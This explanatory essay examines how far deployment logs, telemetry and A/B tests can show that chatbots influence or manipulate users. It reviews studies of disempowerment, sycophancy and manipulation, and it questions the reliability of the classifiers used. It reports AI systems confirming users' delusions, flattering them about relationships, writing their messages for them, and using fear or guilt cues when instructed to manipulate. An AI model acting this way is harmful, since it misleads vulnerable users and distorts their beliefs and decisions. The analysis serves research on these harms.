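# Deployment logs and platform data as evidence of how AI influences people

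## What are deployment data, and what would count as evidence of manipulation in them?

Deployment data are the records that accumulate when people use an AI product after its release. The most relevant products here are chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's users at over 800 million a week. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, and found that in roughly 6% of them the user wanted to know what to do in their own life.

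Researchers worry that chatbots change what their users believe and do, sometimes by illegitimate means, but they have mostly tested this on recruited volunteers. The companies that run chatbots hold records of ordinary use. How much those records can prove depends on what they contain and on the claim in question.

### One user, three kinds of record

An invented user, Ruth, tells a chatbot late one evening that her partner Daniel has cancelled another trip and says she is overreacting. She asks whether she should leave him. The chatbot replies that Daniel is gaslighting her (making her doubt her own judgement) and that she deserves better. Ruth writes back "you're right", asks for help with a message to him and presses the thumbs-up button. She moves out five weeks later.

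OpenAI and Anthropic have both addressed this kind of conversation. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" as an example of a question that ChatGPT should help a user think through without answering. The verdicts that Anthropic says Claude should not give include agreeing, from a one-sided account, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" someone.

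A **deployment log** is the stored record of a real conversation between a user and a released AI system. Ruth's log contains every word that she and the chatbot wrote, in order, which is more than she could recall for a survey. Daniel appears in it only as Ruth describes him. The log doesn't include her talk with her sister that weekend, or show whether she sent the message or had been looking at flats for a month before she opened the app. The company's own analysts may see less than the full log. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool, called Clio until 2026 and now Anthropic Insights, that extracts attributes such as the topic, language and number of turns, groups similar conversations, and shows analysts only the groups. If Ruth opened a new chat the next day, an analysis that takes conversations one at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did, would not connect the two.

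**Usage telemetry** is data on behaviour around the conversation. OpenAI mentions time spent, clicks, and whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. For Ruth, it might show a fifty-minute session, a thumbs-up and a visit on each of the next three evenings. (On Claude's website, the thumbs button also shares the conversation with Anthropic; conversations shared this way are *feedback data*.) Telemetry covers every user and is easy to collect, but it is very hard to interpret on its own. Ruth might have returned because she got good advice, because she is becoming dependent on the chatbot, or because she needed help with her tax return. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but says on the same page that less time in the product often means it worked.

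An **A/B test** is an experiment in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares outcomes. Suppose the company is testing a warmer model and Ruth is in the group that gets it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it compares thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, all in aggregate. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups is probably caused by the version they got. Logs and telemetry have no such comparison built in. But an A/B test averages Ruth's results with everyone else's, and none of the outcomes OpenAI lists would show that she left Daniel.

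### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

**Influence** is any change in a person's beliefs, values or actions that the AI caused. If Ruth would have left on the same day and for the same reasons without the chatbot, the chatbot did not influence her decision, even if its reply was forceful. The *counterfactual* is what she would have believed or done without the AI, or with a different version of it.

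*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they can examine and reject. **Manipulation** bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

Philosophers have not agreed on that definition or any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) sorts most theories into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and adds that some philosophers think no definition will work. What counts as evidence in Ruth's case depends on the definition. On a trickery account, the gaslighting verdict is suspect if it plants a faulty belief about Daniel. On a pressure account, lines such as "only a fool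 would stay" would be evidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, so the chatbot would be manipulating Ruth only if it had a hidden aim, such as keeping her talking.

**Sycophancy** is excessive agreement with or praise of the user. Unlike influence, it is a property of the reply, so a reader can look for it in the text. Anthropic used a classifier (a language model prompted to sort conversations) to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image and may contradict the user to do so. For example, if Ruth wrote that she had treated Daniel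 badly and the chatbot assured her that she did what was right for her, it would be flattering her by disagreeing with her.

A sycophantic reply may have no effect on Ruth. If it influences her through her wish to be in the right, it is also manipulation. The transcript will rarely show which happened.

Some of the relevant facts are not in the chat log. The chatbot's statement to Ruth that "he is gaslighting you" is accurate if Daniel lies to her so that she distrusts her memory. In that case the chatbot has informed her, though partly by luck. Otherwise it has misled her, and the log would be the same either way.

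Other facts relevant to manipulation lie inside the system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when changing the user would have earned the system more reward in training. Under the paper's definition, a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Chat text alone can't establish incentive or intent. Whether manipulation requires intent is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out answers that range from dropping the requirement to blaming designers who took too little care. Dropping it would make logs more useful as evidence, though the other difficulties would remain.

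Whether the influence was covert depends on what Ruth understood at the time. Researchers could ask her, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

The outcome also doesn't determine whether someone was manipulated. The encyclopedia discusses a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution. This is still manipulation, though she may be better off for it. Likewise, whether things turned out well or badly for Ruth would not show whether the chatbot manipulated her.

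### The typical lab study

Most of the firm evidence on AI influence comes from lab studies, in which researchers recruit people and assign them to AI or comparison conditions. The public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are a good example. They are part of a set of nine studies with 10,101 people from crowd-work platforms in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each participant was randomly assigned a policy and rated their view of it from 0 to 100. Participants in the AI groups then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group turned over cards with arguments that leaned the same way. Everyone rated the policy again, and could then sign a petition or donate part of a small bonus to a cause that matched their final view.

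Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so the control group's results estimate what would have happened without the AI. The AI groups changed more than the card readers on several measures, and the researchers could attribute those differences to the AI. They could also check whether manipulative language caused the change. A model explicitly instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model with only a covert goal. Yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in their later beliefs or actions about the policy, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative phrases in logs is therefore a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

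Laboratory experiments lack nearly everything that makes Ruth's case matter. She picked the subject, the hour and the chatbot, and she will live with the result. Participants were paid to discuss an assigned topic in a single session, and in the health and finance studies they chose between fictional supplements or funds. Research ethics limits how much closer experiments can get to cases like hers because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, inducing real harm would be indefensible. They also list companionship and romance among the settings they did not test.

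Cheng and colleagues came closer with a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. This is good evidence that sycophancy shifts how people judge a quarrel just after discussing it. But the researchers deliberately chose fairly low-stakes conflicts, and they measured people's intentions rather than their later behavior.

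How convincing people find advice can differ widely from how much it changes what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after receiving advice from an AI, from another person, or from no one. They judged the AI more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not vary across the conditions. Giving to charity is very different from ending a relationship, so the result is weak evidence that Ruth is safe. There is also some evidence that people do act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. However, those are self-reports, and some of the people may already have been inclined to do what the AI advised.

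### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Writers on this subject often present evidence for a modest claim as if it supported a much stronger one. There are five claims to distinguish, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | Claim | In Ruth's case | Data that can in principle reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI behaved in a certain way | It called Daniel a gaslighter on her word alone | A single deployment log |
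| 2 | Users met that behaviour at a certain rate | Some percentage of relationship chats contain such verdicts | A representative sample of logs and an accurate classifier |
| 3 | Users responded in the chat | She wrote "you're right" and pressed thumbs up | Logs for the words, telemetry for the clicks; an A/B test for whether the version made a difference |
| 4 | The AI caused a change in belief or action | She left because of the conversation | A lab study, or an A/B test that measures the belief or action in question |
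| 5 | The change harmed them or went against their values | She is worse off, or acted against what she cares about | The evidence for rung 4, plus knowledge of her later life and her values |

A screenshot that Ruth posts online supports only a rung 1 claim. Anthropic's finding that 25% of relationship guidance chats contained sycophancy is a rung 2 claim. It describes conversations with Claude, whose users are not a representative sample of the population, and it depends on the accuracy of the classifier used. Telemetry alone does not support even a rung 1 claim, because it does not include what the AI wrote.

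For rung 3, Sharma and colleagues describe groups of conversations in which Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and users answered with phrases like "you're right" and "tell me what to do". Those replies are real behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the users believed Claude, and even weaker evidence that they ended the relationship. Ruth could also close the app without replying and leave her partner the next morning because of what she had read. Rung 4 would then be true even though the log contained no evidence on rung 3.

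Logs mostly fall short of rung 4. Anthropic concedes that it can't measure from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Sharma and colleagues' measure reflects the same limit in its name, *disempowerment potential*. It rates whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". This is about as close to rung 4 as a transcript gets, because the users themselves blame the conversation, but it is still their opinion about what they would otherwise have done.

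An A/B test can reach rung 4, but only for the outcomes the company measures. If people return more often to the warmer model, the company has shown that the model caused an action. To learn whether the model also ended relationships, the company would have to ask people in both groups some weeks later. Even that would only compare one chatbot with another, not with talking to a person, such as the sister Ruth might otherwise have turned to.

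Rung 5 has this problem too. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying that definition to Ruth requires the counterfactual and also a view of what "better off" means for her. Her regret would be some evidence of harm, but a lack of regret would not show that she was unharmed, since most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues identified as having acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews could reveal what happened later and what the person values, but without a comparison group they would not help establish whether the AI caused the outcome.

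Manipulation does not fit on a single rung. An attempt belongs on rung 1, and Akbulut and colleagues count it as a harm whether or not it succeeds. Showing that manipulation succeeded requires rung 4 evidence and some account of *how* the change came about, which a difference between two groups does not provide. The law can require more. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Even if a company accurately reported a very low rate of manipulative replies, a regulator would still not know whether anyone had been harmed.

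## What have companies found by analysing millions of conversations?

A company that analyses its deployment logs can learn things that no experiment could, because the logs contain whatever users typed, whereas researchers choose the topic and participants of a lab study. The company can count how often people ask a chatbot to judge their marriage, and it may find behaviour that nobody had thought to test. Most of the findings are claims about how common something is, so they belong on rung 2.

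The most detailed of these analyses is by Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What the disempowerment study measured

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press them to put the economy above nature when they care more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

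Disempowerment in this sense overlaps with manipulation but is not the same thing. A simple factual error about the forest would disempower the person without manipulating them, but the friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to stay away from an abusive partner may not be disempowering her. Not every change counts as disempowerment either. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they have forgotten how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

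Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the study mostly rates *potential*. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The doctor has the potential to disempower the patient, whether or not it ever happens. They distinguish three kinds of potential and rate each one as none, mild, moderate or severe:

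- **Reality distortion potential** means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, endorsing a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is severe.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** means that the user hands moral judgements over to the AI. Someone who regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong gets a moderate rating, and someone who says they trust only its ethical guidance gets a severe one.
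- **Action distortion potential** means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. "Should I send this now?" is mild. Severe cases involve many decisions in several areas of life.

The classifier would probably rate Ruth's chat moderate for reality distortion potential, because the chatbot endorsed a doubtful belief about Daniel on her word alone. It would probably rate the chat lower for action distortion potential, because she asked for help with only one message.

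Sharma and colleagues also rated four *amplifying factors*, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment. *Authority projection* is treating the AI as a superior and putting its judgement above one's own. *Attachment* is a strong emotional bond with the AI, such as seeing it as a romantic partner. *Reliance and dependency* means needing the AI to get through the day. *Vulnerability* means being in distress or upheaval, such as a mental health crisis.

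### From 1.5 million conversations to a few hundred summaries

The analysis had four steps. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think a model should not empower such people. We can therefore learn little from the results about users who deliberately get Claude to help them manipulate someone else.

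Second, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on all seven scales. Where it rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

Third, Opus wrote a short structured description of what the user and the AI did in each conversation. Fourth, software turned these descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm used the embeddings to sort the descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster. This reduced 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential to 132 cluster descriptions.

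The researchers learned about patterns from these summaries, not from reading users' chats. Phrases in quotation marks in the summaries illustrate the kind of thing people wrote and are not their exact words. To estimate how common each pattern was, Sharma and colleagues had Opus label the cluster descriptions, then counted the conversations in each cluster. For example, if a description mentioned users seeking validation, every conversation in that cluster counted towards the total for that pattern. This method can distinguish a dominant pattern from a rare one, but it can't support precise percentages.

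### How often, and about what

Anthropic's summary of the paper gives the rates as "1 in N" conversations. Several of the figures below come from its chart and are approximate.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
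| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. Sharma and colleagues point out that at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. But they expect rates to differ a good deal between companies because their models and users differ, so the 76,000 is an illustration of scale, not an estimate for ChatGPT or any other product.

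Action distortion potential was the most common of the three kinds at the mild and moderate levels but the least common at the severe level. The definitions may partly explain this. One confirmed delusion can be enough for a severe rating for reality distortion potential, while a severe rating for action distortion potential requires a user to hand over many decisions within a single conversation.

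The subject of the conversation made a large difference. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart). Society and culture came next, along with healthcare and wellness, at roughly 5% each. The rate was under 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations.

An overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the product for. If Anthropic's coding customers all left, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential would jump, even though Claude's behaviour hadn't changed. Anyone comparing two companies, or the same company in two years, would need the rates for each subject.

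In about one conversation in 300, the user appeared to be in extreme difficulty, such as an acute crisis. Researchers could not ethically assign people in that state to a chatbot that confirms their fears, so logs are among the few ways to see how a chatbot responds to them.

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with stronger amplifying factors. Among conversations that already had such potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common when the factors were stronger, most of all for authority projection and attachment. This is a good reason for companies to monitor the factors, but it is weaker evidence that they cause disempowerment, partly because one model rated everything from the same text. A message like "I can't decide anything without you" could raise a user's scores for both reliance and action distortion potential.

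Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of belief in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720, and of action in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), or about 270. Some of the users with distorted beliefs had apparently ended relationships, filed documents, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. In the cases of distorted action, users had typically sent a message drafted by Claude, for example to a partner or relative, and regretted it.

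Sharma and colleagues found no signs of actual distortion of value judgements. Their method could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may not notice for years. For reasons like this, they think their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound. That is reasonable, but the rates could also be too high, because some users may have held the false belief before they opened the app.

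### Who starts it?

In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for reality distortion potential, the user introduced a belief, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on it. In a typical persuasion experiment, the AI introduces the belief.

In one cluster, for example, users thought they were under surveillance or being persecuted. They offered everyday events such as technical glitches or social media activity as evidence, and Claude responded with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, initial suspicions grew into elaborate accounts of organised stalking, sometimes involving intelligence services. Users asked "am I crazy?" along the way and treated each answer as further proof. In another cluster, users believed they were prophets or divine beings.

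Reality distortion potential most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. People asked what a glance, an emoji or a slow reply meant, and Claude told them that the other person loved them, sometimes giving a percentage. The most common cause was excessive validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare, so a company that checked its chatbot only for invented facts would miss most of these cases.

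In most of these clusters, the distortion escalated during the conversation. The logs preserve the order of the messages, so this is decent evidence that users expressed increasingly elaborate beliefs as they went on. It doesn't show that Claude caused the escalation, because someone in the early stages of a delusion might elaborate on it to any listener, or in a diary.

Conversations with value judgement distortion potential usually stayed at the same level. Users repeatedly asked for judgements on the same situation ("am I wrong?", "does he love me?"), and Claude judged the people involved, sometimes dividing the blame by percentage. Users rarely disagreed. In conversations with action distortion potential, Claude most often wrote complete scripts. In one cluster, users consulted it before nearly every message to a romantic interest. It gave them the exact words, the emojis and instructions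 such as "wait 3-4 hours", and they sent the message and returned for the next one.

An AI also influenced the people who received those messages, probably without their knowledge. The study did not measure the effects on them, but Sharma and colleagues suggest studying how users might disempower others through AI.

Anthropic concludes from these patterns that users "are not being passively manipulated". It says that they actively ask for verdicts and scripts, and that disempowerment comes from people voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliges. There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

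The definitions partly guarantee the finding that users seek out the AI's influence. The rating scales for value judgement and action distortion potential describe a user who asks, delegates or outsources, so it's unsurprising that nearly all the users in the value judgement clusters were actively seeking moral verdicts. The scale has no obvious place for a case where Claude nudged someone's values without being asked. Reality distortion potential is instead defined by what the AI does, so its definition doesn't guarantee the finding that users usually sought validation.

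Second, a request doesn't rule out manipulation. A system that exploits people's wish to be right could manipulate even a user who begs for agreement. The logs do provide fairly strong evidence against the idea that the chatbot usually brings up the subject and persuades a reluctant user. Many persuasion experiments test something close to that situation. The live conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants brought their own quarrels to a sycophantic AI, resembles the flagged conversations much more closely.

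### Behaviour that nobody had thought to test

Some of the clusters would be hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues found users who had Claude interpret tarot cards and took the readings as instructions ("don't send", "call tomorrow") about their careers and love lives. Others treated Claude as a spouse and kept "memory files" of names and anniversaries to continue the relationship across sessions. Some who believed they had a cosmic identity cited other chatbots' agreement as independent confirmation.

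That last behaviour suggests an experiment to test whether a second chatbot's agreement makes people more confident in a false belief, even though two models trained in similar ways are hardly independent sources. Without the logs, researchers might not think to run it.

The unexpected clusters also exposed problems with the categories. The scale for authority projection was meant to catch users who submitted to the AI, but it also flagged many who wanted the AI to submit to *them* and call them "Master". A few of the cases were computer code with comments like "Problem solved, my master". One cluster rated moderate for action distortion potential consisted of people asking for complete news articles, mostly on military and political topics, that would get past AI detectors. These people had delegated the writing, but it is doubtful that the articles went against their values, and the more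 obvious worry is about the readers.

### Asking for advice

Anthropic's April 2026 study covered a more ordinary situation, in which people seek personal guidance. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Of the 37,657 guidance conversations it identified, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, but spirituality came up much less often. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. They made up 12% of the conversations, so a 25% rate means about 1,130 sycophantic ones, which is a third of the sycophantic total and about one in every 570 of the 639,000 conversations Anthropic started with. A lab study could have measured how often Claude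 flatters people on each subject, but not which subject produces the most flattery in practice.

The guidance study's 25% and the 8% that Sharma and colleagues found for relationships and lifestyle measure different things. The guidance study considered only people asking what to do, while the 8% is a share of all conversations on the subject, whether or not the person wanted advice. The thresholds also differ, because Sharma and colleagues rate plain sycophancy as *mild* reality distortion potential, and the 8% excludes mild cases. The studies took place some months apart as well. Either figure, though accurate, would mislead readers if reported as the rate at which Claude gives bad relationship advice.

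The guidance study also found that 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Some said they were using Claude because they could not get or afford a professional. People asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. For some of these users, the realistic alternative was no advice at all, so an experiment comparing a chatbot with a human expert would be the wrong way to judge the chatbot's influence on them.

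Anthropic used patterns in the conversations to write artificial relationship scenarios, and trained new models on them. It then had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changes between models.

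### Asking how to vote

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity made up about 0.002%.

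The absolute numbers are also tiny. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.01% would be 25 conversations and 0.002% would be five. The analysis supports the claim that such requests were rare that week, but it couldn't show much about who made them or what Claude replied.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. In October, about one election conversation in fifty asked for a recommendation. If that proportion had held, such requests would have made up about 0.1% of all US conversations on Election Day. It may not have held, though, because what people asked for depended on the contest. Most wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding.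 Voters may know very little about these contests beforehand, so a chatbot's answer could plausibly influence them more.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such request. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

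Taylor set the goal and asked for advice on how to reach it, so this looks more like consultation than manipulation. It's still influence if she would otherwise have voted for Raman. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of usage data that Anthropic had released, likewise found that Americans were getting information from Claude and not recommendations. But information can also influence a vote, because a summary of where two candidates stand can favour one of them through what it includes. The 0.01% measures how often people asked for a recommendation, so it's a poor estimate of how many votes Claude affected.

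### People in distress

OpenAI has published figures on the condition of its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many show signs of three kinds of trouble:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
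| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together to get a total. OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably.

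Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so a product with this many users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal for unrelated reasons. To suggest an effect, the rates would at least have to be higher than those among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, and even then the reason might be that people in distress are more drawn to chatbots.

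The 0.15% figure for attachment is better evidence of influence than the figure for psychosis, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. However, it isn't clear from a log whether the person's friendships faded before or after the chats began.

OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure of one conversation in 1,200 for severe attachment, because OpenAI counts people over a week and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot forty times a week would count once in OpenAI's figures but could count up to forty times in Anthropic's. A weekly figure also misses anyone whose crisis came in a different week, so the number of people affected over a year could be much higher than 560,000 or 1.2 million.

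OpenAI reported mainly relative changes in how ChatGPT responded to these people, which is what matters most for the question of manipulation. It estimates that after an update to GPT-5, responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in the areas it studied, but it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after. On a deliberately difficult set of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, though OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent normal traffic. Readers can therefore estimate roughly how many people showed signs of psychosis in a week, but not how many of them had a chatbot agree with their delusions. Sharma and colleagues estimate how often similar exchanges happened on Claude, but per conversation rather than per person.

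OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. Like other usage data, this doesn't show whether users are becoming more capable or more dependent. Claude and ChatGPT are also both general-purpose assistants, and the rates found for them could be far higher on an app built for companionship, where attachment is what the product offers.

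## How far can these rates be trusted?

Sharma and colleagues report severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, based on labels produced by a language model. A person reading the same conversations would have labelled some of them differently. Such differences hardly matter for common behaviour, but when a behaviour appears in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a classifier can be right nearly always and most of the conversations it flags can still be false positives.

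### Checking a classifier against people

Researchers check a classifier by comparing its labels with those people give the same sample of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a fairly careful check. Three raters labelled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled 100 independently. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back, and 93.9% for whether the user mainly wanted content written. Anthropic had already run two pilots on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and rewritten its definitions until agreement passed 80%.

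Raw agreement between a classifier and people can mislead. If one conversation in a thousand contains a delusion, a classifier that never flags one will agree with people 99.9% of the time. More useful measures are the classifier's *sensitivity* (the share of real cases that it flags) and its *false positive rate* (the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags). *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

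Sharma and colleagues tested their main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 English conversations from feedback data, including extra cases that had looked severe. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched 260 of these ratings exactly (74.29%) and came within one level on 337 (96.29%). The paper's main text reports only the second result, as "over 95%".

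Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. If the human had used all four levels equally often, a classifier that picked levels at random would have passed 62.5% of the time, and one that always answered "mild" would have passed 75%. Some of the mistakes that matter most here also pass. If the human called a conversation moderate and Opus called it severe, that counts as a success, even though it adds one to Opus's count of severe cases.

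The screening step had a larger test, on 5,000 feedback conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 12.07% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any scale. The ratings came from the full Claude classifiers, so the test shows how often a small Claude model agrees with a larger one, not whether either agrees with people. If Haiku dropped the same share in ordinary traffic, correcting for the loss would raise the 0.076% rate to about 0.086%. The share may differ, because Haiku removed 78% of the feedback conversations but nearly 93% of the ordinary ones.

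### When the behaviour is rarer than the mistakes

False positives are a bigger problem. The rate that a classifier reports is a mixture of real cases and mistakes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade text.

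Suppose that Opus detects 90% of severe conversations and wrongly rates 0.05% of the others, or one in 2,000, as severe. Both numbers are hypothetical. The true rate would then be (0.076 − 0.05) / (90 − 0.05), or about 0.029%, well under half the published 0.076%. Of the roughly 1,140 conversations flagged as severe, about 390 would be real cases and 750 would be mistakes.

The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the false positive rate. Only 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations passed the screening step, so Opus could make mistakes only on those. The second column gives these mistakes as a share of the 110,233.

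| False positive rate, all conversations | Same mistakes, as a share of screened-in conversations | True rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.084% | 100% |
| 0.025% | 0.34% | 0.057% | 67% |
| 0.05% | 0.68% | 0.029% | 34% |
| 0.076% | 1.03% | 0% | 0% |

A false positive rate of 0.076% would therefore account for every flag. To produce that rate, Opus would only have to wrongly flag one in every hundred conversations that reached it.

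Mistakes between neighbouring levels could easily produce errors on this scale. Opus rated roughly 6,100 conversations moderate for reality distortion potential. If the true number was close to that, and Opus wrongly rated one in ten of them severe, it would have added about 600 false severe ratings, or 0.04% of the whole sample. Such mistakes would be understandable, but they would make the severe rate much too high.

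Having people check 50 harmless conversations wouldn't settle the question, because even if they found no false alarms, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). To bring that limit down to 0.076%, they would need to check about 4,000 harmless conversations without finding a false alarm. Reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations and counting how many were flagged correctly would be much quicker, although Anthropic's privacy rules restrict which ones its staff may read.

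The rates of *actual* distortion were checked less thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues adjusted their prompts until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many of them while they were searching for those examples. If all of the roughly 720 cases that Opus found were mistakes, it would have been wrong about one in ten of the 7,200 conversations it checked for distorted belief. The researchers would probably have noticed that many mistakes, but a few hundred would be harder to rule out.

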